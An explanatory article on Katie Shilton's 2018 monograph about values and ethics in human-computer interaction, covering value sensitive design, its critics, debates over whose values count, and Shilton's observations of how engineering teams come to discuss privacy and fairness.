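# Katie Shilton's "Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction" (2018)

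## What the monograph is and how it sorts the research

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field that studies and designs how people use computer systems. *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* (2018), by Katie Shilton, reviews three decades of HCI research on how designers should deal with values, meaning what people hold to be important or good in life, such as privacy or fairness. Ethics is a narrower term that refers to specifically moral values. The monograph covers values-oriented design, an umbrella term for all approaches that try to take account of values while people are still designing a technology. It appeared on 16 July 2018 in *Foundations and Trends in Human–Computer Interaction*, a journal of surveys and tutorials (volume 12, pages 107–171). Shilton teaches at the University of Maryland, College Park, and went on to lead PERVADE, a project on the ethics of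 big-data research, and to help lead TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI, according to the university's directory page *Katie Shilton*.

The news of the time prompted the review. Reporters had traced the role of Facebook and other platforms in the 2016 US election. Shilton cites, among other stories, the New York Times report of March 2018 on Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that exploited the Facebook data of millions of people for the Trump campaign. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about bias in mathematical models, had become a bestseller. Designers had started to speak out about the psychological tricks that phone apps use to hold attention, and universities reported more demand for ethics courses in computing. Shilton welcomed the attention but pointed out that HCI had worked on the problem for decades without finding clear rules for avoiding biased design.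 She attributes this to how thoroughly people and systems are entangled. Technologies have unpredicted effects, users react in unpredicted ways, and designers can hardly list everyone a product will affect.

The monograph is a narrative review, in which Shilton selected the literature, grouped it and argued from it. A systematic reviewer would have fixed a search and a coding scheme in advance and reported on whatever the search found. Shilton is also a participant in the field. Shilton wrote or co-wrote fourteen of the works in the reference list, and the illustrations come from Shilton's own observation of design teams. The talk *Finding Values Levers* describes two projects Shilton observed: a laboratory's development of phone software to track users' locations and habits, and the design of a future internet architecture. A narrative review is a good way to learn which positions people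 hold and how they connect, but it cannot measure which design methods work, since that would require comparing teams that used a method with teams that did not.

### How fast the field grew

The introduction's only measurement is a count of publications. Borning and Muller (2012), in *Next steps for value sensitive design*, searched the ACM Digital Library, a large database of computing papers, for the phrase "human values" and found 20 papers for 2000 and 113 for 2010. Shilton repeated the search and found more than 210 by 2017. She notes in a footnote that scholarly publishing as a whole grows by an estimated 8–9% a year, and that research on human values outpaced that rate only in the earlier period.

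The number of papers grew from 20 in 2000 to 113 in 2010, or about 19% a year. At the background rate of 8–9%, it would have reached only 43 to 47. By 2017 it had grown to 210, or about 9% a year, and the background rate would have brought it to between 194 and 207. On these figures, interest in human values surged in the 2000s and then grew at about the background rate.

However, the background rate is probably too high. It comes from Bornmann and Mutz (2014), *Growth rates of modern science*, who counted the references cited in papers from 1980 to 2012 and sorted them by the year of the cited work. Scientists cite literature less as it ages, so this method undercounts work from the early years and overstates the growth since then. When Bornmann and Mutz counted publications instead, they got roughly 3% a year. In a later paper with the same title, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined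 four databases and got 4.10% a year, though as an average over about three and a half centuries. At 3 to 4% a year, 113 papers would have grown to about 140 or 150 by 2017, which would mean that Shilton's footnote understates the second period's growth relative to the background.

The better comparison would be with the growth of the ACM Digital Library itself, since a fast-growing database will contain more mentions of nearly any phrase. A paper can also mention a term without studying it. When Shilton added the word "ethics" and searched only abstracts, the total rose above 4,000 papers, most of them published after 2000, but that search would also catch a paper that merely discusses ethics approval for an experiment. The counts show that more people were using the vocabulary, but they are weak evidence of how many were changing their designs.

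### Criticising technology

Shilton divides the literature into critique and action. Critics examine existing technologies and ask whom they serve, while other researchers try to address values as they design. In *The Turn to Practice in Design Ethics*, a later review of research on designers at work, Öz, Dindler and Lindberg (2025) describe the division as partly chronological, saying that early critiques shaped how the field understood values and that researchers then developed methods for building ethical thought into design.

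The classic critique is Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner, a political theorist, argued that people can judge machines and structures for their political qualities as well as for their efficiency. An artifact can be political in two ways. Its design may settle a dispute within a community, giving one group what it wants without the need for a law. Or the technology may require, or at least strongly favour, a particular kind of political relationship, as the atom bomb favours a strict chain of command.

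Winner's best-known example of technology settling a dispute is a set of about two hundred overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks from the 1920s to the 1970s, deliberately had them built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, away from the beaches.

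Winner's example of Moses's low overpasses may be wrong. Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls the story counterfactual, a small myth that survives because it is useful in arguments about whether buildings can control people. According to a passage in the online discussion thread *Do artifacts have politics?*, a Bloomberg News writer who also had doubts measured 20 of the original overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway in 2017 and compared them with 20 bridges, viaducts and overpasses on other parkways of the period. The clearances on the Moses road were substantially lower. This supports the claim that the overpasses were unusually low, but does not show whether the reason was racism or cost. Winner's general question does not depend on the example, but without it a reader has less reason to think that designers often exclude people deliberately, and more reason to look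 for unplanned exclusion.

Much of the later critique concerns this. Öz and colleagues write that Shilton stresses feminist, anti-racist and postcolonial perspectives, and the reference list suggests what each involves. Feminist critics ask whose body and whose work the designer had in mind. Rachel Weber studied military cockpits, which engineers had sized for men, and Judy Wajcman asked whether household appliances had reduced women's labour or added to it. Anti-racist critics look for products that treat white users as the norm and examine how race sorts people online. danah boyd, for example, described how race and class shaped American teenagers' choice between MySpace and Facebook. Postcolonial critics such as Lilly Irani and colleagues examine design methods, which engineers tend to take from rich countries to poorer ones as if the methods were culturally neutral.

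In each case the critic uncovers an assumption that the designers did not know they were making. But critique does not give designers a procedure to follow. A cockpit engineer who has read Weber knows what went wrong in the last aircraft but still has to work out whom the next one will exclude.

### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design (VSD) is the best-known attempt to supply the procedure. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington have developed it since the mid-1990s. Designers using VSD go back and forth among three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, they work out whom a system affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In empirical investigations, they study the people concerned, using interviews, surveys, experiments or any other social science method. In technical investigations, they examine how an existing mechanism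 helps or hinders a value, or build a new one that supports it.

The practical advice of Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, comes to roughly the following steps:

1. Start from a value, a technology or a context of use, whichever is most central to the project.
2. List the stakeholders. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or its output. An indirect stakeholder never uses it and feels its effects all the same, like the patient whose details sit in a hospital's record system.
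3. Write down the benefits and harms for each group. Almost anybody could count as an indirect stakeholder of something, so give priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat.
4. Translate the benefits and harms into values. An intrusion becomes a matter of privacy, for instance, and a better mood a matter of well-being and perhaps of creativity.
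5. Define the central values with help from the philosophical literature, precisely enough to study them.
6. Look for conflicts between values, and treat them as constraints on the design instead of either/or choices.

A project on web browsers shows how the investigations inform one another. Friedman and colleagues wanted browsers to obtain informed consent for cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. In the conceptual investigation, they divided informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then used these criteria to assess Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer over five years, beginning in 1995. Cookies had become more visible in that time, but in 1999 both browsers still accepted all of them by default, and neither told users what harm or benefit a given cookie might bring. So the team redesigned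 the Mozilla browser, adding a sidebar that showed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red. Clicking on a cookie opened a tool for managing it. Trials during development revealed a problem that the conceptual work had missed: people who face constant requests for consent grow numb to them and click by rote. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Friedman and colleagues fairly call the project a proof of concept, since it shows that the method can lead to a working design, but not that another method would have led to a worse one.

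Looking for indirect stakeholders can change a study as well as a product. In another project, researchers put a large screen in an office showing a live view of the plaza outside, to see whether it would benefit workers as much as a window. When they listed the stakeholders, they included the people crossing the plaza, who did not know they were being shown. The team surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, whether the image went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. A study of office workers alone would have recorded heart rates and creativity but not these privacy concerns.

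Conflicts are hardest where stakeholders disagree about nearly everything, as they do in city planning. The developers of UrbanSim, a program that simulates urban growth over twenty years or more, committed to fairness, accountability and democracy. They left all other values to the users, who choose the indicators they care about, from the loss of farmland to the use of public transport. This affected the software's design because some residents care a great deal about walkable streets, and a simulation that models walking needs a much finer spatial grid than one that models only cars.

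The set of value sensitive design (VSD) methods had grown by 2017, when Friedman, Hendry and Borning described fourteen in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, including value scenarios, value sketches and a set of prompt cards for design teams. They call VSD arguably the most widely used approach of its kind. This is the inventors' own judgment, though a Google Scholar search for the phrase did return over 3,500 works. VSD also has critics, including Borning, who co-wrote both the early account and the survey. He and Muller argued in 2012 that VSD overclaims.

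### Other ways of acting through design

Participatory design, a largely Scandinavian tradition, treats future users as full partners. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, researchers and graphic workers' unions together designed computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. The designer runs workshops, builds rough mock-ups with future users, and tries to even out differences in power so that a clerk can contradict a manager. Shilton and Anderson (2017), in *Blended, Not Bossy*, describe it as a process in which diverse stakeholders may represent their own values, while a VSD team may interview people and then do the analysis without them. Participants can show how the work is really done and who stands to lose from a new system. It is harder to account for people who are not included in the process, and indirect stakeholders often aren't.

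Values at Play is a method for designing video games that Mary Flanagan and Helen Nissenbaum developed with colleagues. The designer identifies the values in a project, expresses them in rules, rewards and characters, and then watches people play to see whether the values come across. Watching play will quickly reveal a conflict if, for example, the story promotes cooperation but players earn points for betrayal. Gilbert Cockton's worth-centred design starts with the outcomes that people would find worth having. The designer traces each feature to one of those outcomes, and a feature that leads to none of them has little reason to be in the product. Öz and colleagues, following Shilton, describe both approaches as more artistic than VSD and more concerned with experience than with rational analysis.

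In reflective design, which Phoebe Sengers and colleagues proposed in 2005, the designer picks out an assumption that everyone in the field shares, asks what it neglects, and builds a system around that, so that users and designers both notice the assumption. Critical designers, as Stables describes them in *Critiquing design*, use design itself to criticise society and culture, often with objects that nobody means to sell. Richmond Wong and colleagues, whom Shilton cites, drew workbooks of fictional products that raised various privacy problems and used them to get people thinking about values. The findings are people's reactions, which with a real product would come after launch, when changes are expensive.

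Critical making, Matt Ratto's term, shifts the emphasis from the object to the act of building it. Participants read some social theory, build a simple device related to it, and argue as they go. The device may barely work, but participants should get a sense of how abstract questions, such as those about ownership or surveillance, arise in small decisions about parts and code.

These last approaches blur Shilton's division a little, since a fictional product is both a critique and a piece of design. The division is still useful because it separates researchers by what they offer a working designer. Winner's essay gives an engineer a question to ask, VSD provides a list of things to do, and critical making provides a brief experience that may or may not carry over to the job.

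### From the map to the workplace

The chapter that maps the research is the longest, at fourteen pages. Winner looked for politics in an overpass, Friedman and colleagues ask stakeholders what matters to them, and participatory designers let participants make part of the decision. These researchers are unlikely to all mean the same thing by a value, or to look for it in the same place. Chapter 3 therefore covers controversies over what the words "values" and "ethics" signal, whether values belong to people, technologies or practices, and whose values should count.

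Shilton leaves those disputes open in Chapter 4, which, in the introduction's words, "departs from controversies to build a practice-oriented way forward". Its eight pages cover values advocates (people in or alongside a design team who raise ethical and social concerns), schemes that bring social scientists into laboratories, values levers (work practices that open a conversation about values), ethical system development, and toolkits for designers. Chapter 5 covers cultures of ethics within HCI, data-intensive design, and problems that design methods struggle to address. The three-page conclusion considers how the field might move forward.

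## The arguments over what values are, where they lie and whose count

Shilton opens the chapter on controversies with vocabulary, and asks why some authors write "values" and others "ethics".

### Values or ethics

"Values" is the broader word and the easier one to study. Friedman and colleagues define a value as what a person or group considers important in life, and later authors keep quoting the definition, as *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* does in a discussion of care robots. Designers can apply it by asking people in interviews what matters to them. But it is broad enough to include winning or a tidy desk, since these are important to some people. The care-robot paper warns against treating values as mere preferences, though the definition doesn't distinguish the two. Friedman and David Hendry have since added "a focus on ethics and morality", as Cociancig and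 Heuer report in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

"Ethics" commits an author to more, since a moral claim needs a justification. The designer has to show that a design is right, not just that people asked for it. That leads into moral philosophy, where the main theories have been in dispute for centuries. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, reviewed eighteen approaches and found that few adopted a particular ethical theory. Those that took a moral stand usually committed to a value, such as social justice. Donia and Shaw see this as a way to state a design's moral content without having to choose between theories. That is sensible for a team with a deadline, but it doesn't explain why the team should prefer that value to another.

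Some researchers have moved away from the word "values". Gilbert Cockton renamed value-centred HCI "worth-centred design". Reijers and Gordijn want designers to consider virtues, or traits of good character, and therefore the habits a product encourages.

Authors could end much of this dispute by saying which sense of "values" they mean. The difference between what people care about and what is right would remain, and it comes up again in the argument over whose values count.

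### People, technologies and practices

Shilton notes that some scholars treat values as attributes of people, others as features of technology, and others as elements of practice. To see what difference this makes, suppose a company installs a shared calendar that shows everyone's free time to all their colleagues by default.

If values belong to people, the researcher should ask the employees about theirs. Some will say that they care about privacy, and others that they are glad to arrange a meeting without ten emails. A setting that lets each person choose would be an obvious way to serve both groups. But people's answers depend on who is asking, and an employee may well praise openness to a researcher whom the employer has hired. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* challenges the idea that values are inner preferences that people can report. It applies discursive psychology,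 which studies what people do by talking, to designers' answers to interview questions about values. On this view, a designer who says "we care about privacy" might be defending their work, so the statement may be weak evidence of what guided it.

If values are features of technology, the researcher should look for them in the calendar itself. Its default favours coordination over privacy in any office where people leave the settings alone. Dix (2017), in *Where are the values?*, a position paper that Shilton cites, finds values at several levels of a system. An interface designed only for people with a fixed address excludes homeless people. At a deeper level, the internet's transmission rules include "slow-start", under which a computer sends data slowly, speeds up until some of it goes missing, and then backs off. On a rural connection that keeps dropping for a few seconds, the sender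 backs off repeatedly and data moves very slowly. Dix connects this with the internet's Cold War roots and the threat of nuclear attack. That history is doubtful, since engineers added slow-start in the late 1980s to relieve congestion. But, as with Winner's overpasses, the rule has the same effect on rural users whatever the reason for it.

If values are elements of practice, the researcher should observe how people in the office work. Perhaps managers book every gap they see, and employees respond by filling their afternoons with fake meetings. Nothing in the software requires this, and a survey could easily miss it. A rule against booking meetings before ten might then help more than a new setting. Dix gives a similar example. A family lives across a busy four-lane road from the children's school, and when they don't dare to cross on foot, they drive a mile to the nearest turning point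 and come back on the other side. Each school run passes the council's traffic counter four times. The council sees a busy road and may remove pedestrian crossings to help traffic flow, which is the opposite of what the family would want. The rubber strip that counts cars has almost no politics built into it, and the harm comes from how the council uses the count.

VSD itself takes a mixed view, in which the effect of a technology depends on its features, its context and the people who use it. That is plausible, but it makes it easy to slide from one location to another without noticing. In 2013 Shilton, Koepfler and Fleischmann argued that researchers were conflating several categories when they discussed values, and proposed six dimensions for separating them. Agency, unit and assemblage describe the source of a value, while salience, intention and enactment describe the value itself. Applied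 to the invented calendar, they come to something like this:

| Dimension | Question for the researcher | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Can the source make choices? | An employee can decide to hide an afternoon. The default decides nothing, but affects what colleagues see. |
| Unit | Is the source an individual or a group? | One employee wants privacy, and the company wants quick scheduling. |
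| Assemblage | Does the value come from people, from technology or from a mixture? | The pressure to be available comes from the default together with managers who book every gap. |
| Salience | How much does the value matter here? | Privacy may be a side issue for the designers and central for someone who sees a doctor every Tuesday. |
| Intention | Did anyone mean to promote it? | The designers may only have wanted to save people a few clicks. |
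| Enactment | Does anyone act on it? | The software lets people hide appointments, but nobody does. |

A researcher who surveyed the employees and one who inspected the default could use these dimensions to see that they had studied different things and might not disagree. The framework does not rank the locations. Shilton and colleagues illustrated it with examples from existing research. These examples show that the dimensions fit a range of cases, but not that two researchers would describe the same case the same way.

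The calendar example suggests that all three locations are legitimate. Researchers go wrong when they use evidence about one to draw conclusions about another, for instance when they find that employees value privacy and infer that the employees' calendar protects it.

### Whose values count

VSD gives designers a list of values to start from, with thirteen entries by Cociancig and Heuer's account. Autonomy, privacy, identity, informed consent and ownership concern the individual, while trust, courtesy, accountability and freedom from bias concern dealings between people. The other four are calmness, human welfare, environmental sustainability and universal usability, meaning that everyone can use the system. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that the list is incomplete and offer it as a heuristic. It can help, since the designers of the calendar, thinking only about scheduling, might not have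 considered calmness until they saw it on a list.

VSD's founders have changed their minds about whether such values are universal. Cociancig and Heuer describe the early position as vaguely permissive. Friedman and colleagues then maintained that some values are universal, but Friedman and Hendry later wrote that VSD "does not articulate a definitive answer".

Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected in 2009 to using such a list. As Shilton and Anderson report, they argued that VSD "privileges known values over value discovery", because a researcher who arrives with categories is less likely to notice a value that fits none of them. They proposed methods that treat the respondent as the expert. Suppose employees dislike the calendar because it makes them look idle. A researcher with the list might file this under privacy and recommend a button for hiding free time. That could make things worse,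 since colleagues may wonder what the employee is doing during the hidden hours.

Borning and Muller objected that some writing on VSD implies "more authority on the part of the researcher than we believe is appropriate". They wanted researchers to temper claims about universal values, put lists of values in context, give participants a stronger voice and make clear when the researcher is speaking. Muller later described the underlying problem as a failure to distinguish the researchers' own values from those they attribute to other people. Readers who can't separate the two can't check whether participants would recognise the account of their values. Some VSD researchers now describe their own background and stance in their papers, which helps readers judge the account, although the researchers still write it.

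Culture makes both problems harder. Shilton cites "(Whose) value-sensitive design" (Alsheikh, Rode and Lindley, 2011), a study of long-distance relationships in an Arabic cultural context. A standard list of values is hard to apply to a couple's communication, since what counts as privacy, and from whom, may depend on what their families expect. A designer could agree with the couple that privacy matters and still build the wrong thing. In Values at Play, Mary Flanagan and Helen Nissenbaum deal with this partly by admitting a bias towards values from liberal, egalitarian democracies. They also say that their method doesn't need any value system to be universal.

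Researchers still often choose the values themselves. Cociancig and Heuer started from 474 publications and kept 37 that applied VSD to AI systems. Autonomy appeared in 17 of those studies, privacy in 15 and universal usability in none. Most values came more often from the literature or the researchers' own moral outlook than from observation of the people concerned. This supports the worry of Le Dantec and colleagues, although it doesn't show which values the researchers missed. Cociancig and Heuer also left out studies that extended VSD or built it into another method, and those could include studies that changed the method in response to such criticism.

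### What people value and what they ought to value

Other critics think that researchers using VSD accept stakeholders' views too uncritically. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that asking stakeholders for their values cannot separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims" (quoted in Conwill, Levis and colleagues, *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, 2025). Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins similarly argue that researchers find out what stakeholders value and turn it into what they ought to value, a criticism that Shilton and Anderson take up. These critics call the error the naturalistic fallacy. Strictly speaking, that is G. E. Moore's name for defining "good" in terms of natural properties, but the VSD literature uses it for David Hume's problem of inferring "ought" from "is".

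Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give sustainability as an example of a value that designers would have missed if they had only asked people what mattered to them. The public long ignored it, until environmental ethicists widened the discussion. Agreement between developers and users can also hide a problem. Shilton and Anderson cite an observation by Phoebe Sengers and colleagues that race, gender and economics shape people's assumptions without their noticing, so developers and users are unlikely to question an assumption they share.

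VSD doesn't rely only on asking people. Its conceptual investigations draw on philosophy, and its list of values includes some that stakeholders may not mention. The objection therefore has most force against a team that skips the conceptual work or treats survey results as the end of the argument. But even a careful team needs some way to settle conflicts. Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, lists the lack of any moral justification for trade-offs as one of VSD's three main problems. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) still faults VSD as poorly equipped to tell defensible values from user preferences.

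Each group of critics would repair VSD by strengthening the part that the other distrusts. A team that followed Le Dantec and colleagues would drop the list and let participants define the values, but would then have no standard for rejecting a value that participants sincerely hold. A team that followed Manders-Huits would judge participants' values by a moral theory, which gives the researcher the authority that Borning and Muller wanted to reduce. If most of the employees with the shared calendar thought it fine to display the reasons for a colleague's sick leave, the first team would have to record that as a local value, while the second could overrule them.

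The conflict is smaller than it looks, though, because Le Dantec and colleagues are mainly concerned with finding values and Manders-Huits with justifying them. A team can interview people without a list of values and then ask whether their answers withstand criticism. Participants can help with the second step, since they have reasons as well as preferences. But if participants still disagree with the theory, both groups of critics have to give someone the authority to decide.

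One response is to choose a moral theory openly. Jacobs uses Martha Nussbaum's theory that everyone should have access to ten central capabilities. The list is open to revision and leaves room for local differences. Conwill and colleagues use virtue ethics, which asks what a good life is and which character traits it requires. They examine existing products from the perspective of a particular virtue tradition and catalogue recurring design patterns that uphold its virtues, so that other designers can reuse them. To try this out, they documented seven such patterns for social media based on Catholic Social Teaching, the Church's doctrine on human dignity and the common good. They then interviewed 24 technology researchers and practitioners, who generally found that the patterns expressed the intended virtues, and who liked how they encouraged intentional conversations and personal connections.

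The project goes further than most in turning an ethical theory into something a designer can use. However, the interviews tested only whether technologists recognised the virtues in the patterns, not whether people who used a site built from them would live any better. Conwill and colleagues rely on virtue ethics itself to connect the two, arguing that if the designs foster virtue, the technology tends towards the common good. A reader who rejects the premise can reject the conclusion. The method also works with any virtue tradition, so a team must still decide whose to use.

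Both groups of critics assume that designers should first find the right values and then put them into the design, though they disagree over whether to find them by discussion or by fieldwork. In *Values as Hypotheses* (2015), which Donia and Shaw summarise, JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves call this usual approach "identify/apply" and question it. Drawing on the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, they treat a value as a hypothesis about a situation, which helps a designer to see what is going on, what could be done and how each course of action might change things.

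With the calendar, a designer might start with the hypothesis that the problem is privacy and hide everyone's free time for a month. If people still complained, mostly about meetings that broke up their day, the designer would learn that they wanted control over their time more than secrecy. The privacy hypothesis would have been useful even though it was wrong. This approach gives stakeholders' views and philosophical ideas the same standing, as sources of things to try.

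It still needs a standard, because someone has to judge whether the month went well, and the manager and the part-time employee may judge differently. Trials are also a poor guide to harms that take years to appear or that fall on people outside the trial. And a hypothesis needs testing, which few VSD teams seem to do more than once. Only one of the 37 studies Cociancig and Heuer reviewed reported repeating any phase of the design. They also cite an earlier review of VSD projects outside AI, where four of 17 reported doing so.

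In the same paper, JafariNaimi and colleagues urged scholars to include stories from concrete situations of design practice. Shilton cites this as the reason the monograph uses examples from observed design teams.

### How much power designers have

All of these proposals assume that a designer who has worked out the right values can act on them. Shilton includes this assumption among the controversies, asking how far designers influence the values associated with a technology. Donia and Shaw's review addresses the same question.

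Donia and Shaw began with approaches they knew and followed citations backwards and forwards. They kept approaches that dealt with ethics or values during the design process and that researchers had cited about five times a year or otherwise recognised as influential. This gave 22 candidates, which they cut to 18 after reading them in full. They also searched for critiques relevant to moral commitment or designers' power, and narrowed 55 papers to 13.

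They classified each approach by its normative orientation and by how much agency it assumed designers have. Normative orientation was strong if the approach named particular values or theories that design should serve, moderate if it prescribed a process for uncovering values, and weak if it offered at most a list of options. Designer agency was high if the approach presented design as a mainly technical task led by designers, moderate if it presented design as a political task in which social groups compete, and low if it located power in the wider culture.

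| | Strong or high | Moderate | Weak or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative orientation (18 approaches) | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Designer agency (18 approaches) | 12 | 6 | 0 |

No approach assumed low designer agency, and only one of the thirteen critiques did, a 2008 chapter by Patrick Feng and Andrew Feenberg. VSD was classed as weak in normative orientation and high in designer agency. Even design justice and feminist HCI, which deal extensively with how power shapes people's lives, assumed moderate and high designer agency respectively.

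Donia and Shaw left out participatory design, which lets users share in decisions, so their result describes eighteen well-known approaches and not the whole field. The ratings also involve judgement. Their table puts Philip Brey's disclosive computer ethics, a method for uncovering the values hidden in computer systems, in the moderate normative group, while their text discusses it alongside the strong ones. But changing a few ratings would not make the low-agency column large.

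The column is empty partly because anyone who writes a method for designers has to assume that designers can follow it. Donia and Shaw admit that their own recommendations make the same assumption. They complain that people who write these methods overlook the things that constrain designers, such as managers' incentives and consumers' expectations, and so don't treat them as things to change. The designers of the shared calendar may all agree that it should hide free time by default. But if employers buy it because it shows them who is free, the designers will have to persuade their own managers, and perhaps the customers, before they can set that default.

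## What observation of design teams shows

Designers have to notice an ethical problem before they can argue with a manager about it. Shilton's fieldwork with design teams, which she described in a dissertation and several papers, is mostly about how designers come to notice such problems.

### Three engineering projects

Shilton's method was participant observation, in which a researcher joins the group under study. She first studied the Center for Embedded Networked Sensing (CENS), a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, where she worked from 2007 to 2010. Its engineers wrote tracking software for phones, including a program that logged a person's location every thirty seconds to estimate their carbon footprint and exposure to air pollution. Shilton and Anderson count 20 computer scientists and statisticians on the team. In her dissertation, *Building Values into the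 Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies* (2011), Shilton counts 30 people, including undergraduates and project coordinators. She interviewed all of them, took notes during more than 500 hours of contact over two years, and analysed 25 of the team's publications.

In the second project, Named Data Networking (NDN), researchers on ten US campuses are trying to redesign the basic rules by which the internet moves data. At present a computer fetches a file from a particular machine. Under NDN it would request the file by name, and any machine with a copy could supply it. Shilton joined the project in 2011. *Engaging Values Despite Neutrality* (Shilton, 2017) draws on her three years with the team, about 50 hours of field notes and 13 interviews.

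The third, Public Health, Nanotechnology and Mobility (PHeNoM), began in 2014. Its engineers were developing tiny chips and phone readers that would let people test their blood at home for signs of stress or vitamin deficiency. Shilton and Anderson both took part.

In all three projects the observers were also there to promote attention to values. CENS had hired Shilton specifically to work on privacy.

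### How ordinary work starts a conversation

The idea of values levers grew out of an interview question that didn't work. Shilton asked CENS students who was in charge of the personal data in their projects, and they gave vague answers. One asked why it mattered. The students were building systems in a field that rewarded elegant algorithms and databases, so they seldom thought about the data those systems carried. When she asked where the data went and who could access them, some students could trace every step, while others had no idea.

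She then looked for moments when the team did pay attention to the data, and found that these often came during routine work. She called the practices that prompted them values levers. They started conversations and helped the team agree on certain values as criteria for the design.

Testing was the clearest case. CENS developers tried out their own and each other's software before giving it to outsiders. One graduate student showed a map of her recent movements during a presentation, and her colleagues could see from the erratic line that she had been cutting through parking lots and gas stations to avoid rush-hour traffic. She took the map down at once, but the teasing went on for weeks. Another time, a colleague with access to her location data teased her for not leaving the house all weekend. She later attributed some of her interest in privacy to that experience, and she became the lead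 developer of the laboratory's privacy software. Another student had been unconcerned about privacy until he tried out a health survey that asked about eating, sleep and exercise. According to Shilton and Anderson, such experiences contributed to a consensus on privacy as a design principle.

But the shock can wear off. A staff member who gasped at seeing her home and workplace on a map said that after more testing it was "no big deal". The laboratory's director gave her own location data to anyone who wanted it. Testing shows developers what the data reveal, but it doesn't necessarily make them more cautious. A developer who has carried a tracker for months is also a poor judge of how a new user will feel.

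In a similar case, the NDN team asked members to set up webcams in their offices to test a video program. NDN relies on pervasive caching, in which machines across the network keep copies of whatever passes through them, so nobody controls where an image ends up. One staff member realised that his camera was broadcasting the office's high-school interns, and wondered whether to put up a sign telling visitors that they were waiving their image rights to "the [entire] future internet". He knew how caching worked, but had not thought about what it meant for someone walking past a camera. Staff pointed the cameras at the ceiling or out of the window, which protected the interns but did not change the caching.

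Working with people from other disciplines was also a lever. Statisticians at CENS kept asking what the data meant. When a student planned a map summarising what people had recorded in each area, the lead statistician objected that a single "favorite flower" might misrepresent a varied set of observations. Such discussions led the team to adopt the principle of legibility, which holds that people should be able to understand what their data reveal.

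University ethics review was a weaker lever, although it exists to raise ethical questions. Students treated it as paperwork and left much of the writing to a staff member. One student lost all respect for the review board when it approved what he considered the most invasive project possible and objected only that some forms were not in a locked cabinet. The review took place outside the design meetings, and the students didn't think the reviewers understood the systems. CENS's leaders valued the process more than the students did, so it may have stopped some bad ideas early without prompting much discussion.

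### Why a concrete setting helps

Shilton (2015), in *That's Not An Architecture Problem!*, suggests an explanation. What counts as private or fair depends on the social setting, and software engineers often work at a level of abstraction that leaves the setting out. A lever brings the setting back into their work. For example, an NDN researcher working on communication between cars had to deal with connections that came and went, so the cars could not send everything. Someone had to decide which data should go first, and fairness became part of the technical problem.

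Outsiders had less success when they asked the NDN team to imagine a problem. Shilton and a council of outside experts posed scenarios, such as which features might help a government wiretap the network. One project leader replied that it would be very difficult to do anything if the team had to consider every possible consequence. Another called a different issue "an applications problem", to be solved by whoever built programs on top of NDN. Some members also described the network as neutral, equally open to good and bad uses, though the same people argued heatedly about how well it would resist surveillance. In *Engaging Values Despite Neutrality*, Shilton reads these claims partly as an expression of another value, interoperability, since network engineers want their designs to work with anything built later. She concludes that developers need lived experience of a technology's social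 side, and that outsiders should encourage this over imagination where they can.

The evidence for ranking experience above imagination is mixed. In the 2015 paper, Shilton listed imagining users and their needs as one of NDN's levers. She also described a legal scholar's presentation on how the US government wiretaps the internet, which started a debate about whether the design should support wiretapping law. Several participants called such interdisciplinary discussions pivotal to their awareness of social concerns. A well-informed talk about a hypothetical use can evidently raise this awareness too, though perhaps it helped that the scholar described methods already in use.

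The two projects differed in too many ways for a comparison to settle the matter. CENS made programs that people would use directly, while NDN made infrastructure that few would notice. The CENS team shared a laboratory, but NDN's members mostly met by video or telephone. Shilton and Koepfler (2013) found that NDN's face-to-face retreats encouraged interdisciplinary work and discussion of moral values, though formal presentations took up much of the time. Shilton was at CENS daily and at NDN occasionally. Any of these differences could explain why CENS engineers talked about values more often.

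Relying on experience has two drawbacks. Developers draw on what is familiar to them. NDN's examples included reading the New York Times and driving in heavy traffic, which are a narrow basis for a global network. The experience can also come too late. NDN's first test applications arrived in the third year of funding, after the team had made important decisions about how to name and route data.

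### The values advocate

A team can also bring in someone whose job is to raise these questions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue for this in *Ethicist as Designer* (2013). They say engineers lack the expertise to find the values that stakeholders overlook. This role gives the ethicist a good deal of authority, which is what worried critics in the dispute over whose values count.

Much of an advocate's work is translation. At CENS, Shilton and the laboratory's leaders turned privacy into more specific principles, including that people should control their own data. The engineers then designed the Personal Data Vault. In earlier CENS systems, a phone sent its data straight to the application's provider. With the vault, the data would go first to storage that the user controlled, and the user would decide what to pass on. At NDN, Shilton led a multi-year effort to explain the network's social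 consequences. *Anticipating Policy and Social Implications of Named Data Networking* (Shilton, Burke and colleagues, 2016), which came out of that effort, argues, for instance, that NDN could expand people's options for free speech and anonymity while making it harder for data to be forgotten. During the drafting, one engineer complained about "hand-wavy" sentences saying that NDN would affect some value without explaining how.

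Advocates can also spot conflicts early, because they know where other projects have run into them. For example, openness in a system often compromises privacy or security. As newcomers, they also ask about things the team takes for granted. On PHeNoM, the researchers asked the engineers to consider the scale on which the device would display vitamin levels, since the choice of scale can make the same deviation from normal look large or trivial.

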